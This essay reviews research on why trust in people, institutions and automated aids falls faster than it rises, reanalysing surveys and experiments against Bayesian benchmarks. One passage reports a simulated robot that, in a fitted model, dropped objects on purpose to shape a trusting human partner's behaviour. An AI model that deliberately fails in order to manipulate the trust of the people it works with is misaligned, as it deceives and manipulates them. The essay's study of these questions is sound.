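Slovic gave four reasons why trust is easier to destroy than to build. First, bad events are more visible, since they are usually definite incidents such as accidents, lies and discovered errors, while good performance is often indistinct. He asked, for example, how many positive events a single day of safe operation represents. Second, bad events carry more weight once people notice them, which is the effect the survey measured. Third, people find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Fourth, distrust sustains itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that could correct their view and interpret later events to fit it.

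Strictly defined, negativity bias concerns only how much weight people give to evidence they have noticed and believed. Visibility and avoided contact affect which evidence reaches them. Slovic's point about avoided contact is an example of the hot stove effect that Denrell describes.

Slovic's remark that people learn more from an accident than from a safe day fits the diagnosticity account. It also means some of the asymmetry he found may be a sensible response to rare events.

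### What people already believed

Many people disliked nuclear power before they read the hypothetical news. They may have given the bad news more weight because it fitted what they already thought, a tendency psychologists call confirmatory bias. If so, the asymmetry should weaken or reverse among people who trust the industry.

Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, used two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply, to test the role of initial trust. People who distrusted an industry had less trust in it after both good and bad news than people who trusted it, which is unsurprising because they had started lower. But the nuclear survey also asked how informative each event was. Distrustful people judged bad news to be more informative than good news, and they rated bad news as more informative than trusting people did.

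In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon tested the two explanations against each other in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the larger effect overall, but most of the British public leaned against such food, so either explanation could have produced the result. When they grouped respondents by attitude, people clearly for or against the food interpreted events to fit their views. Among people with intermediate attitudes, bad news still had more effect than good news.

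The result for undecided people is the best evidence in these surveys that some negativity bias remains after accounting for prior attitudes, but it isn't conclusive. A person can be undecided about genetically modified food and still expect its regulators to do a decent job. Bad news about the regulators would then be more surprising than good news and should count for more. The bad events may also have been more serious than the good ones.

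The asymmetry can reverse when the news is about a different industry. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, attributed 12 new items, six good and six bad, to either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, but for pharmaceuticals, good news tended to raise trust more than bad news lowered it.

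Eiser and White describe a similar contrast for food additives, which is relevant to Slovic's point about credibility. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people trusted messages saying a food colouring was harmful more than messages saying it was safe. Later experiments reproduced this only among people who already disliked colourings. When the additive was a vitamin, reassuring messages tended to have the larger effect.

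These patterns seem to conflict with the odds rule, under which good news should move a distrustful person further than bad news. In the surveys, distrustful people reacted more to bad news, perhaps because they doubted that the good news was true. Managers have strong reasons to publicise good record-keeping, whether or not it is real, and to suppress a report that they falsified records, so a report of falsification that gets out anyway is more believable. Discounting good news for that reason is sensible, but it can also be a way to avoid changing one's mind. To tell the two apart, a study would have to measure how much people believed each report.

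### Single events and standing policies

Slovic's list mixed single incidents with general policies. "An accident occurs at a plant in another state" describes one event, while careful selection and training of employees is a policy. White and Eiser expected policies to affect trust more, because people can infer from a policy how the plant will behave repeatedly. They sorted Slovic's items into events and policies and reanalysed his data, then ran a second study with new items that separated the two more cleanly.

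| News about the nuclear industry | Rise after good news | Fall after bad news | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data, events | 2.50 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's data, policies | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.2 |
| New items, events | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| New items, policies | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.0 |

Impact could reach 7 points in Slovic's data and 3 in the new study, so only the ratios are comparable. In both studies, single bad events lowered trust about twice as much as single good ones raised it. For policies, the asymmetry was small in Slovic's data and absent in the new study. For pharmaceuticals, good policies had more effect than bad ones.

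The difference makes sense if people are responding to how much they learn from each item. They expect a quiet day at a plant, so they learn more from an accident. Someone unsure whether a plant keeps good or poor records should learn about as much from either answer. A general tendency to give bad news more weight would not obviously affect events and policies differently. However, the bad incidents on the list may just have been more vivid, and White and Eiser's items were not matched for severity.

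A clear mistake does not always lower trust. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which 64 people rated eight events at a nuclear plant. In each event, the managers judged a situation to be dangerous or safe, rightly or wrongly, and either told the public or kept quiet. In one, they shut the plant and warned residents because a faulty warning system had raised a false alarm. This error raised trust, and by more than when the managers detected and announced a real danger. Trust fell by far the most when the managers missed a danger and then concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted missing a danger, even though that example involved a toxic release.

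On average, correct judgments changed trust by −0.19 and incorrect ones by −0.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants seem to have cared more about whether the managers were cautious and open than about whether they were right. This makes sense for a plant where a missed danger can kill people and a false alarm stops production for a day. It also shows why errors should not all be treated as equivalent. An automated aid that flags a sound prescription for checking and one that passes a dangerous prescription have each made one mistake, but people may react to them in opposite ways.

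In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) surveyed 393 student nurses about risks at work, rather than public hazards, and about how openly managers communicated those risks. Open communication mattered for building trust, as it had in the nuclear example, and the results were also consistent with the asymmetry principle. The asymmetry is therefore not limited to nuclear power or to people who dislike a technology.

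### Reading the odds and living through an outcome

Survey respondents are told about events, but users of a system experience its failures themselves. *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023) compared described and experienced information using a money game played by Chinese college students. A player could choose a safe option, which gave both players ¥10, or a risky one, which gave either ¥15 to each or ¥8 to the player and ¥22 to the partner.

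Some participants learned that if they took the risky option, their partner would choose how to split the money. Others learned that a random draw would decide. The computer simulated the partners. Participants rated their preference from 1 (entirely for the safe option) to 9 (entirely for the risky one) and estimated the chance of an even split.

In the first experiment, 138 students gave these ratings, saw one outcome and rated again. Those who had preferred the safe option saw what the risky option would have brought. In the second, 148 students read that the chance of an even split was either 80% or 20%. Zhu and colleagues compared the students' answers before and after they read this.

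| Information | Who decides the split | Change in preference, good / bad news | Change in estimated chance of an even split, good / bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | Partner | +0.40 / −1.32 | +3 / −11 points |
| One outcome | Random draw | +0.26 / +0.53 | −1 / −2 points |
| Stated chance | Partner | +0.73 / −0.83 | +18 / −10 points |
| Stated chance | Random draw | +0.47 / −1.67 | +27 / −18 points |

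With a partner, one unfair outcome lowered the preference for the risky option about 3.3 times as much as one fair outcome raised it. For the estimated chance, the ratio was about 3.7. The benchmark applies fairly directly here, because Zhu and colleagues asked people what they expected. The average starting estimate across both versions of the game was between 55% and 58%, and the odds rule then gives a ratio of about 1.3. People therefore seem to have reacted too strongly to the unfair partner.

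The size of this excess is uncertain because each group had only about 35 people and reactions to the unfair outcome varied widely. The asymmetry in preferences was at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the asymmetry in estimates was somewhat clearer.

A single random draw hardly changed people's estimates, which is reasonable if they believed the draw was fair. Their preference for the risky option rose slightly after a bad draw. Zhu and colleagues attribute the stronger reaction to partners to the pain of betrayal, which a lottery can't cause. An equally good explanation is that people learn something about a partner from the partner's choice, whereas the result of a fair draw doesn't help them predict the next one.

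When people read the chances instead, the asymmetry in their estimates reversed. Although 80% and 20% are equally far from their starting estimate of 50%, they moved further towards the good news than towards the bad. With a partner, their preferences rose and fell by similar amounts, but with a random draw, bad news had about 3.6 times the effect of good news.

The payoffs could partly explain the stronger reaction to bad news. The risky option pays the player more than ¥10 on average whenever the chance of an even split is above about 29%. Someone who starts out thinking the chance is 50% should already prefer the risky option, so being told that it is 80% gives them no reason to change their choice, while being told that it is 20% does. It is therefore reasonable for bad news to affect the choice more, even though both pieces of news are equally strong evidence.

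Zhu and colleagues conclude that trust is more vulnerable to experience than to description, but the experiments differed in other ways. The comparison resembles White and Eiser's contrast between policies and events, because a stated chance summarises many cases while a single outcome is only one. The second experiment also admitted only people who had already estimated the chance of an even split at exactly 50%. In the partner version, only 26.6% of those screened qualified and 62.5% had expected a lower chance, so the experiment in which trust looked resilient excluded the people who trusted partners least.

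### From imagined news to a system in use

In Slovic's survey and the ones modelled on it, people are asked to predict how their trust would change after a hypothetical event, such as an accident or a cover-up. They may instead report how much they think such news ought to matter. The answers are therefore better evidence of which kinds of news people consider important than of how much an event would change their trust.

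Evidence from a real disaster suggests some caution. Eiser and White recount that Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 km away. But the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. Chernobyl was a foreign plant under different management, so a local accident might have had more effect. Slovic's students also gave relatively little weight to an accident in another state.

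The scale from 1 to 7 also limits how large the asymmetry can appear. Good events in Slovic's data had an average effect of 2.50, so even if every student had given every bad event the maximum of 7, the ratio would have been 2.8, well below the 5.3 for the pharmacists who rated their trust after each case. Someone who expects 19 quiet years for every year with an accident should react 19 times as strongly to the accident as to a quiet year, but can't express this on the scale. The ratio of 2 for single events is therefore poor evidence of overreaction, and some students might have underreacted.

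Questions about one imagined event also can't show how trust changes over a series of events. A second failure means something different after a hundred successes than right after the first failure. Eiser and White acknowledge this limit for their false alarms, referring to the boy who cried wolf. People who welcome one cautious mistake may lose patience after several. The surveys don't show how quickly trust recovers, either.

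People living near a plant also can't switch to another source after a bad report, as users of an aid can, so the nuclear ratings measure trust but not reliance. The money game is closer to using an aid because its participants rated two options they could choose between, but they received only one piece of news.

Using a system also makes its successes easier to see. Much of Slovic's explanation depends on good performance going unnoticed, since a day without an accident is not news. When an experiment tells people after every answer whether their adviser was right, they can see successes as easily as failures, so any asymmetry that appears there must have some other cause.

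## Human advisers whose accuracy changes

Advice experiments resemble the ordinary use of an aid more than surveys do, because people answer a series of questions with an adviser's help and can learn how good the advice is. In many of these experiments the adviser is a person, so any asymmetry in the results can't be a reaction to machines.

Most of these studies use the judge-adviser method, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, called the judge, first estimates a quantity alone, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. If the judge first says 300 km, the adviser says 400 km and the judge settles on 330 km, the judge has moved 30 of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. If the experimenter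 then reveals that the true distance is 380 km, the judge learns that the adviser's estimate was off by 20 km and their own first estimate by 80 km. A higher weight on the next question would suggest that the adviser's reputation had risen.

The weight of advice can fall because the adviser has disappointed the judge or because the judge has become better at the task. An average weight can also misrepresent how people use advice. A judge who ignores the advice on seven questions and copies it on three has an average weight of 0.3 without ever choosing an answer between their own estimate and the adviser's.

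### Good and bad advisers who become average

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants first received either accurate or inaccurate advice, and then both groups received advice of average accuracy. According to Love and colleagues, people who started with accurate advice reduced the weight they gave it by more than the others increased it. Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that people form opinions of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

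This asymmetry is between blocks of good and bad advice, not between one error and one success, but it resembles what researchers find with automated aids. Since it also occurs with human advisers, the asymmetry by itself is not evidence that people especially distrust machines.

The result also doesn't establish that judges gave bad evidence too much weight, because the best weight doesn't change linearly with the adviser's error. If a judge's own estimates are typically off by 4 points, an accurate adviser's by 1 and an inaccurate adviser's by 8, the formula based on error variances gives a best weight of 0.94 for the accurate adviser and 0.20 for the inaccurate one. If both advisers then change to being off by 4.5, halfway between 1 and 8, the best weight for each becomes 0.44. A judge who learned this perfectly and had no bias would lower the weight of the once-accurate adviser by 0.50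 and raise the weight of the other by 0.24, so the drop would be about twice the rise. If both advisers changed to being off by 3.5 instead, the drop and the rise would be about equal.

A better test would compare the two groups at the end, once both had received the same average advice for a while. An unbiased judge who still remembered the first block would give more weight to the adviser who had started well, and one who had fully adjusted would weight both equally. If judges gave less weight to the adviser who had started well, they would have overreacted to the decline.

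Yaniv and Kleinberger attributed this pattern to risk aversion. According to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), they argued that people weigh the risk of bad advice from an average adviser more heavily than the benefit of good advice, and so treat average advisers much like bad ones. Bailey and colleagues could not obtain the data from three of the four studies, but they looked for the same pattern in 129 other data sets with 17,296 participants. People gave advice an average weight of 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

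They take the small gap between poor and neutral advisers as support for risk aversion. The support is weak, because their own statistical model showed a difference between the two (p = 0.037) and most judges were responding to a description instead of a record. The low weight given to neutral advisers is more striking, because these advisers were often other participants. The right weight for them would have been about 0.5 if one assumes equal competence, as *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) recommends in such cases. People seem to give advice too little weight even when the adviser has done nothing to disappoint them.

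### One source that gets worse and recovers

Love and colleagues gave the same people advice that became less accurate and then recovered. In their colour-estimation task, the blue share of the display varied between 40% and 60%, and participants saw the true answer after every trial. At first the recommendations were off by at most 1.5 percentage points. Then, for 20 trials, they could be off by up to 10 points, before returning to their original accuracy. Nobody told the participants where the recommendations came from, although most participants probably assumed they came from the computer.

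| Advice | Average error of first estimate | Average error of advice | Average error of final estimate | Weight of advice | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Inaccurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The last column shows the best weight according to the formula, if people's errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the errors in the advice. The weight people actually gave fell by 0.25 when the advice got worse and rose by 0.14 when it improved again, so the fall was about 1.8 times the rise.

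Practice is one possible reason for the incomplete recovery, since people's first estimates had improved and they needed less help. Love and colleagues doubt that it is the only reason, because the final estimates were worse in the last stretch than in the first. The improvement in people's own estimates also lowered the best weight for the advice by only about 0.01, while the weight people gave the advice was 0.11 lower in the last stretch than in the first.

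People responded too weakly when the advice got worse and even more weakly when it recovered. They lowered the weight they gave it by about 38% of the best reduction and raised it by only 21% of the best increase. Their weight was nearly right while the advice was bad but much too low while it was good. Copying the accurate advice would have halved their final error. The asymmetry therefore remains after allowing for how much each change should have mattered, but it does not come from overreacting to bad advice.

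Some extra caution is reasonable after a source has become unreliable. But for caution alone to explain the difference between 38% and 21%, people would have had to expect the bad kind of advice on about one in six trials throughout the last stretch.

The "simple averaging strategy" in the study's title concerns a different question, whether people treat distant advice differently from advice close to their own first estimate. Love and colleagues fitted three models to each person's answers. In the first, people move a constant fraction of the way to the advice. In the second, they move a larger fraction of the way when the advice is distant, as if doubting themselves, and in the third a smaller fraction, as if doubting the source. The constant-fraction model fitted best for 63 of the 89 people before the bad stretch and for 50 after it, but for only 36 both times. The fraction could be anything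 from 0 to 1, not only one half. It could also change from one stretch to the next, so the strategy is compatible with the asymmetry but doesn't explain it.

People also gave surprising advice some benefit of the doubt. The average weight was 0.59 on the last accurate trial and still 0.50 on the first inaccurate one, before anyone had seen the right answer. Most of the fall to 0.32 came after feedback showed how wrong the advice was.

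### What one estimate can rule out

Love and colleagues suggest an explanation based on variability. Someone who trusts a source believes that its estimates are always close to the truth, so a single estimate far from the truth contradicts that belief. Someone who distrusts a source believes that its estimates vary widely, so an estimate close to the truth does not contradict that belief, because some will be close by luck. They offered this explanation after seeing their results and did not test it.

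The ranges in their experiment show what the explanation implies. Suppose a person thinks that a source is either accurate, with errors spread evenly up to 1.5 points either way, or erratic, with errors spread evenly up to 10 points either way. An erratic source comes within 1.5 points of the truth 15% of the time, and an accurate one always does. An estimate within 1.5 points therefore multiplies the odds that the source is accurate by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and an estimate further off reduces them to zero.

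| Belief that the source is accurate | After a close estimate | After an estimate further off | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 0% | 22.5 |
| 50% | 87% | 0% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 26% | 0% | 0.24 |

On this explanation, the asymmetry follows from the evidence rather than from a bias. All the ratios in the table follow the odds rule, with a close estimate counted as a success. The drop to zero comes from the sharp limits, which real sources do not have. If even an accurate source behaved erratically one time in fifty, one estimate further off would still lower a 95% belief that the source is accurate to about 28%.

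In the last row, someone who already thinks the source is erratic should change that belief about four times as much after a close estimate as after another bad one. The explanation therefore does not predict that failures always affect beliefs more than successes do. An experiment could test this by giving people a poor adviser and asking them after each answer how accurate they think it is. If their opinion still changed more after bad estimates than after good ones, variability could not be the reason.

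This explanation accounts less well for why the weight stayed low after the advice had recovered. By the end of the bad stretch, a person should have been certain that the source was erratic. But if they still allowed a 5% chance that it had since improved, three close estimates in a row would raise this to 94%. The final stretch lasted at least 25 trials, which was enough time for the weight to return to its earlier level.

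People may instead learn the size of a source's errors gradually. For example, someone might keep a running estimate of the advice's average squared error and, after each trial, move it a tenth of the way toward the latest squared error. This person learns at the same rate from good and bad advice. Yet with errors like those in the experiment, the best weight for them to put on the advice takes about five bad trials to fall to 0.5 and about nine accurate ones to rise back to 0.5. Recovery is slower because squaring makes large errors dominate, so one error of 10 points adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of 1 point.

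Gradual learning of this kind would make trust quick to lose and slow to gain, even without any special sensitivity to failure. It also implies that people who see more accurate advice after a bad stretch should recover more trust on average. Love and colleagues varied when the bad stretch came, so some participants had more than twice as many accurate trials after it as others, but they found no reliable effect. With only about 30 people for each timing, they could have missed a moderate one. The variability explanation accounts well for a sharp fall in trust after the first clear failures, but some of the lasting damage may still be due to a bias.

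### Low reliance without low trust

Researchers can't tell from the weight of advice alone whether people underestimated the source or failed to use what they knew about it. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, compared people's use of advice with a Bayesian optimum calculated for each trial. Participants judged the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial advisers. One adviser was more accurate than the participant, one was less accurate, and five were equally accurate. Most of those five differed in how confident they were or in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. People gave better advisers more weight but still favoured their own judgment too much, and the resulting loss was especially severe with the better advisers.

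In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants how accurate they and each adviser were, and participants still gave the advice too little weight. Not knowing the adviser's quality was therefore not the main problem. The advisers' accuracy was stable, so the experiments do not test whether a decline matters more than an improvement. They do show that people can give advice little weight without having a low opinion of the adviser. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, the weight of 0.57 in the first stretch, before anything had gone wrong, probably reflects the same preference for one's own judgment.

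People can continue to think too highly of human advisers even after seeing their advice. In an account published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), researchers describe an experiment in which participants gave each adviser a star rating after completing a task. The researchers showed the average ratings to a second group at the start, hoping to make its expectations more accurate. But the first group had rated the advisers too highly, and the second group became even more optimistic. High initial expectations may have outweighed any extra sensitivity to errors. Even if people lose trust easily, they do not necessarily end up trusting an adviser too little.

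Human advisers may also change their advice to protect a good reputation. In the model of *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), advisers with better reputations need to be surer of success before they recommend an experiment. This result depends on the assumption that as an adviser's reputation improves, a failure hurts them more relative to how much a success helps. The assumption is plausible for an adviser with a good but short record, but less so for one whose ability is almost beyond doubt, because a single failure would do little to change their reputation. If trusted advisers are this cautious, they will fail less often than other advisers, and people will have good reason to learn more from each failure.

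## Trust rated after every trial with an automated aid

Some researchers who study automation ask people to rate their trust after every trial, instead of inferring it from the weight of advice.

In a 1992 experiment that Yang and colleagues summarise, John Lee and Neville Moray asked participants to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. It had two pumps and a heater, and participants could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

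People who updated their trust correctly could have produced much the same curve, though later researchers often cite this result as evidence that trust is quick to lose. Someone who expected two faults in 50 trials should lose 24 times as much trust after a fault as they gain after a normal trial. With so few faults, the experiment also couldn't show whether the asymmetry persists when errors are common.

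Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, proposed that two feedback loops drive trust. When an aid gives valid advice, people trust it more and check it less. Skipping the checks usually has no bad consequences, so they check even less the next time. A failure starts the opposite loop, which lowers trust and makes people check more. Manzey and colleagues expected this second loop to be much stronger. They tested this on 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Failures did have stronger effects than reliable performance. However, the students rated their trust only five times, so a rise from one rating to the next could reflect several correct diagnoses.

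The first loop can also hide errors. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 18 people accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had looked at all the readings that contradicted it, apparently without taking them in. An unnoticed error can't lower trust, so people who have stopped paying attention may miss the failures that would correct their opinion.

In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues collected ratings more often and included many more errors. Twenty-one people played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. Their only information about each glass was a warning light that showed whether a simulated monitor had judged it faulty. After passing the glass or sending it for examination, they saw its true condition and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Each person inspected 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Failures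 changed the ratings more than successes did, and both had less effect as people got used to a monitor.

Yu and colleagues tried to remove the ceiling effect. If someone gave ratings of 6, 7 and 7 after three consecutive successes, the researchers discarded the last rating, because the person might have wanted to go higher. This deals with the most obvious cases, but a person at 6 can still rise by only one point and fall by five. It also means the remaining successes start from lower trust than some of the failures. Everyone began with the perfect monitor, which may have made the later failures more surprising.

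### Forty pictures and forty ratings

The picture-recognition study by Yang and colleagues avoids several of these problems. Its 75 participants, whose average age was 23, first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, a task meant to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended the left or the right picture, and they chose again. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100.

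The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred. They answered before and after seeing its advice, so the researchers could sort the trials by whether the participant's first answer and the aid's advice were correct.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
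| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two other combinations hardly ever occurred, because they require a person to reject an answer on which they and the aid agree.

The fairest comparisons are between rows that differ only in whether the aid's advice was right. When people were wrong both before and after the advice, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6, an asymmetry ratio of 2.6. When they were right both times, trust fell by 3.7 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 after a right one, a ratio of 3.1. In both comparisons, the fall exceeded the rise by a little over 0.6 of a standard deviation (p < 0.001).

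### Whether the participants overreacted

The odds of success were 2.3 for the aid that was 70% reliable, 4 for the 80% aid and 9 for the 90% aid. The observed ratios are slightly above the first of these odds and below the other two, so if anything, participants seem to have reacted too weakly to failures.

This comparison is too demanding, though, because participants didn't know the aid's reliability and had to learn it. Suppose a learner starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates by Bayes' rule. The learner's estimate changes most in the early trials, when the learner still expects success only about half the time. The average ratio over the session is therefore lower than the aid's odds of success.

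| Aid's reliability | Odds of success | Learner's average fall | Learner's average rise | Learner's ratio | Learner's final estimate | Participants' final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 69 | 57 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 79 | 74 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 88 | 82 |

Averaged over the three groups, the learner loses 4.6 points after a failure and gains 1.8 after a success. The participants' trust changed by similar amounts, falling by 3.7 to 5.0 points and rising by 1.2 to 1.9. On these figures, the study is good evidence of an asymmetry but not of a bias against errors. A learner that started with a firmer or more favourable opinion would give somewhat different numbers, but its ratio of losses to gains could easily be 3 as well.

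Pooling the groups could still hide opposite mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that the aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of the changes in trust. If the ratio was about 3 in every group, people overreacted to the failures of the 70% aid and underreacted to those of the 90% aid.

The final ratings suggest that the changes did differ. Participants with the 90% aid saw eight more successes and eight fewer failures than those with the 70% aid. If both groups had started at the same level, even the smallest changes in the first table (1.2 points up and 3.7 down) should have put the 90% group about 39 points ahead by the end. They finished only 25 points ahead. The simplest explanation is that the ratio was higher for the more reliable aid, as it should have been, but that the groups were too small for a direct test to detect the difference. Different starting levels could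 also explain the smaller gap.

The ratings support only limited conclusions because the scale ran from no trust to complete trust, not from a 0% to a 100% chance of being right. With two pictures to choose from, an aid that guesses is right half the time, so a sensible person might rate it 0. An aid that is right 70% of the time would then be rated 40, and one that is right 90% of the time would be rated 80. The learner's rises and falls would double and their ratio would stay the same, but the participants' changes would be only about half as large as they should have been. Other readings of the scale would change the ratio too. The ratings are therefore consistent with correct updating but don't establish it.

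### When the person's own answer was right

The first table also shows that when people were right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched and ended up wrong. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias because the aid made the same mistake in both cases and only the consequence differed. After correct advice, the final outcome made no significant difference to trust.

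A less critical explanation is that participants decided whether to switch, and were probably more willing to when they trusted the aid. The trials where they switched may have started from higher trust, which had further to fall. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to assign the consequences at random, for instance by cancelling the penalty for some wrong answers after the person had committed to them.

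The change in trust also depended on whether people had been right without the aid. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a wrong answer but by only 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the person had been right at first and by 4.2 when the person had been wrong too, although this second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance on the same question.

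This too can be a reasonable response to the evidence. A question that the person got right alone was probably easy, and an error on an easy question reveals more about an aid than an error on a hard one. A correct answer is better evidence of skill when the person got the question wrong. People might also care less about an aid's general accuracy than about whether it is right when they are wrong, since otherwise it can't improve their answers.

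### High trust has further to fall

If ratings follow the odds rule, failures should lower high trust more than low trust, and successes should raise it less. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found signs of this with a robot that cleared a table. Their data came from 222 people who watched videos of the robot reaching for three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. For each object, people either let the robot continue or stepped in and picked it up themselves. They lost no points for a dropped bottle but nine for a broken glass. After each object, they answered four questions about their trust, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

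The higher someone's trust, the more they lost after a failure and the less they gained after a success. Part of this could come from the limits of the scale, since someone already at the maximum of 7 can't go up. Random variation in the ratings would have a similar effect, because an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one whatever the robot does. Chen and colleagues' statistical model allows for this variation, which makes that explanation less likely, but the model doesn't remove the limit at 7.

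When people stepped in, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly. Someone who always takes the glass away never sees the success that might change their mind, as in the hot stove effect.

The pattern also affects when a failure does the least harm to trust. Chen and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. When programmed to keep trust as high as possible, the robot went for the glass first, while trust was still low and there was little of it to lose. When programmed to maximise the team's score, it sometimes dropped bottles on purpose so that an overly trusting partner would step in before it reached for the glass. The second approach scored better, averaging −1.36 against −1.65. These results follow from the fitted model and don't show how real partners would react to deliberate failures.

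### Most people do not follow the average

The Beta model gives failures and successes separate weights to distinguish a bias against errors from the asymmetry that the odds justify. Guo and Yang fitted the model to trust ratings from 39 people, who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones detected threats correctly 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and each person gave 100 ratings. Guo and Yang generally found higher weights for failures, but participants varied, and four almost always reported trust near zero.

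Chung and Yang (2024) repeated the exercise in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, with 130 people and a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. They sorted participants by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it, and found the same three groups as Guo and Yang. "Bayesian decision makers" had moderate or high trust that the model predicted well, "disbelievers" had very low trust, and "oscillators" gave ratings that swung too widely to predict.

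| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Across the whole sample, a failure weighed about 1.6 times as much as a success, but in the largest group, failures weighed slightly less than successes. The disbelievers made up 19% of the participants but accounted for nearly half of the total failure weight. Without them, successes would weigh more than failures on average (1.92 versus 1.64).

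The majority's trust still fell further after a failure than it rose after a success. At the group's average starting trust of 64%, the fitted weights make the fall about 1.5 times as large as the rise, whereas equal weights would make it 1.8 times as large. On this model, the group was therefore a little too forgiving, although an experimenter who looked only at the ratio of 1.5 would have reported a negativity bias.

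Even the disbelievers' bias is less certain than it looks. They typically rated the detector about 12 out of 100, although it was right about two times in three. A rating of 12 probably meant that they thought the detector was not good enough to use. They can hardly have believed that it was right only 12% of the time, because they could then have done the opposite of what it recommended and been right 88% of the time.

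The model can't represent this, because it treats a rating of 12 as a 12% chance of success. In the long run, it can keep trust that low in a detector that is right 66% of the time only if failures weigh about 14 times as much as successes. The disbelievers' fitted failure weight is 15 times their success weight. It may therefore be that large because they rated the detector so low, rather than because they reacted strongly when it failed. The same problem affects the four people with near-zero trust in the smaller study. A better test would ask participants for both a trust rating and the chance that the next alert will be right.

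The ratings were related to behaviour. Disbelievers followed the detector without looking at the images in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the largest group. They detected threats about as well as the others did, but checking the images took time away from a second task, keeping a moving circle on target. They averaged 562 out of 1,000 on that task, against 695 for the largest group, so distrust hurt their performance even though the detector was poor.

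A popular explanation of strong reactions to machine errors is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines perform almost without error. If it is right, people with the highest expectations should react worst when a machine fails. Chung and Yang measured these expectations beforehand on a five-point scale. The disbelievers, the group with the most persistent distrust, had the lowest average, 1.55, compared with 1.88 for the Bayesian decision makers and 2.14 for the oscillators. High expectations therefore don't explain the disbelievers' distrust. The oscillators fit the explanation better, but there were only 14 of them.

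### Pharmacists and pill images

Most of the participants in these experiments were young, and few had professional experience with the task. Kim and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry also appears when licensed pharmacists do a realistic version of their work. In one block of 100 trials, the pharmacists saw the system's judgement while they checked a prescription. In another, the system interrupted only if it disagreed with their decision. After each trial, they learned whether they and the system had been right.

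The system's errors were plausible. In 93% of them, it confused pills of the same colour and shape. Even so, trust changed by an average of 15.80 points after an error, several times the falls of about 4 points in the picture-recognition study.

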